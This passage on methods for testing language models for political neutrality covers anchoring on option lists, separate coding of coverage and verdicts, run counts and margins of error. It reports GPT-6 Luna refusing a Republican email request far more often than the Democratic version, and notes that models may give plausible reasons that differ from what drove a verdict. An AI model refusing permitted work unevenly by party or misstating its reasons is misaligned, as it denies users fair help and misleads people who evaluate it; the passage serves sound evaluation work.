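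On questions of value, the tester can shift the list of options in one test and, in another, keep the list the same but add strong new evidence for one option, such as a higher estimate of climate damage. If the recommendation changes a lot when the list shifts but hardly changes when the evidence is added, the model is probably basing its recommendation on the list rather than the evidence.

#### Recording coverage and verdict separately

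For each answer, the tester should record which views it describes, how much space and evidence it gives each one, and how much it hedges. The tester should record the verdict separately, as none, a particular figure, or a figure that depends on a stated condition. A single label such as "balanced" would hide these details. The tester should also note the reason given for the verdict, although a model may choose a figure because of the list and then give a different, plausible reason.

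Whoever codes the answers should record the recommended figure without seeing the list, and a computer should then check whether that figure was in the middle. Coders then don't have to judge whether an answer sounds moderate, which they might disagree about as much as Claude and DeepSeek did about neutrality. People should still check a sample of the coding, even when AI graders agree, because models can make the same mistakes. Anthropic found that its AI graders agreed with each other more often than human graders did.

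Keeping the two records separate also shows how often users would see the bias. Suppose a model gives a verdict in 20% of its open-ended answers, and 75% of those verdicts follow the middle of the list. Only 15% of its open-ended answers then show the bias, but a user who insists on a verdict might see it 75% of the time. A tester should therefore report results for both open-ended questions and questions that demand a verdict.

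Records of real use can help researchers decide how much weight each kind deserves. In a week of conversations that Anthropic analysed in 2026, about 0.01% of American conversations with Claude included a request for advice on whom or what to vote for. That is roughly one in 575 of those that touched on politics or social issues. Requests for policy recommendations may be more common.

#### How many runs are enough

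One answer to each question is not enough to measure a model's neutrality. In one of The Stochastic Parrot's tests, GPT-6 Luna refused the Republican version of an email request in 7 of 10 runs and the Democratic version in 1 of 10. If those are its true rates, a tester who ran each version once would have a 37% chance of not seeing the model refuse only the Republican version.

The number of runs also limits how small a shift the test can detect. If a model picks an option about 60% of the time, 100 runs with each of two lists give a margin of error of about 14 percentage points on the difference between them. With 400 runs each, the margin falls to about 7 points. But extra runs on a single question can't show whether the habit is general, so it is better to spread them over many topics. Sixty topics with three lists and 50 runs of each would require 9,000 answers, about 6% as many as the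 requests in the Swedish election audit.
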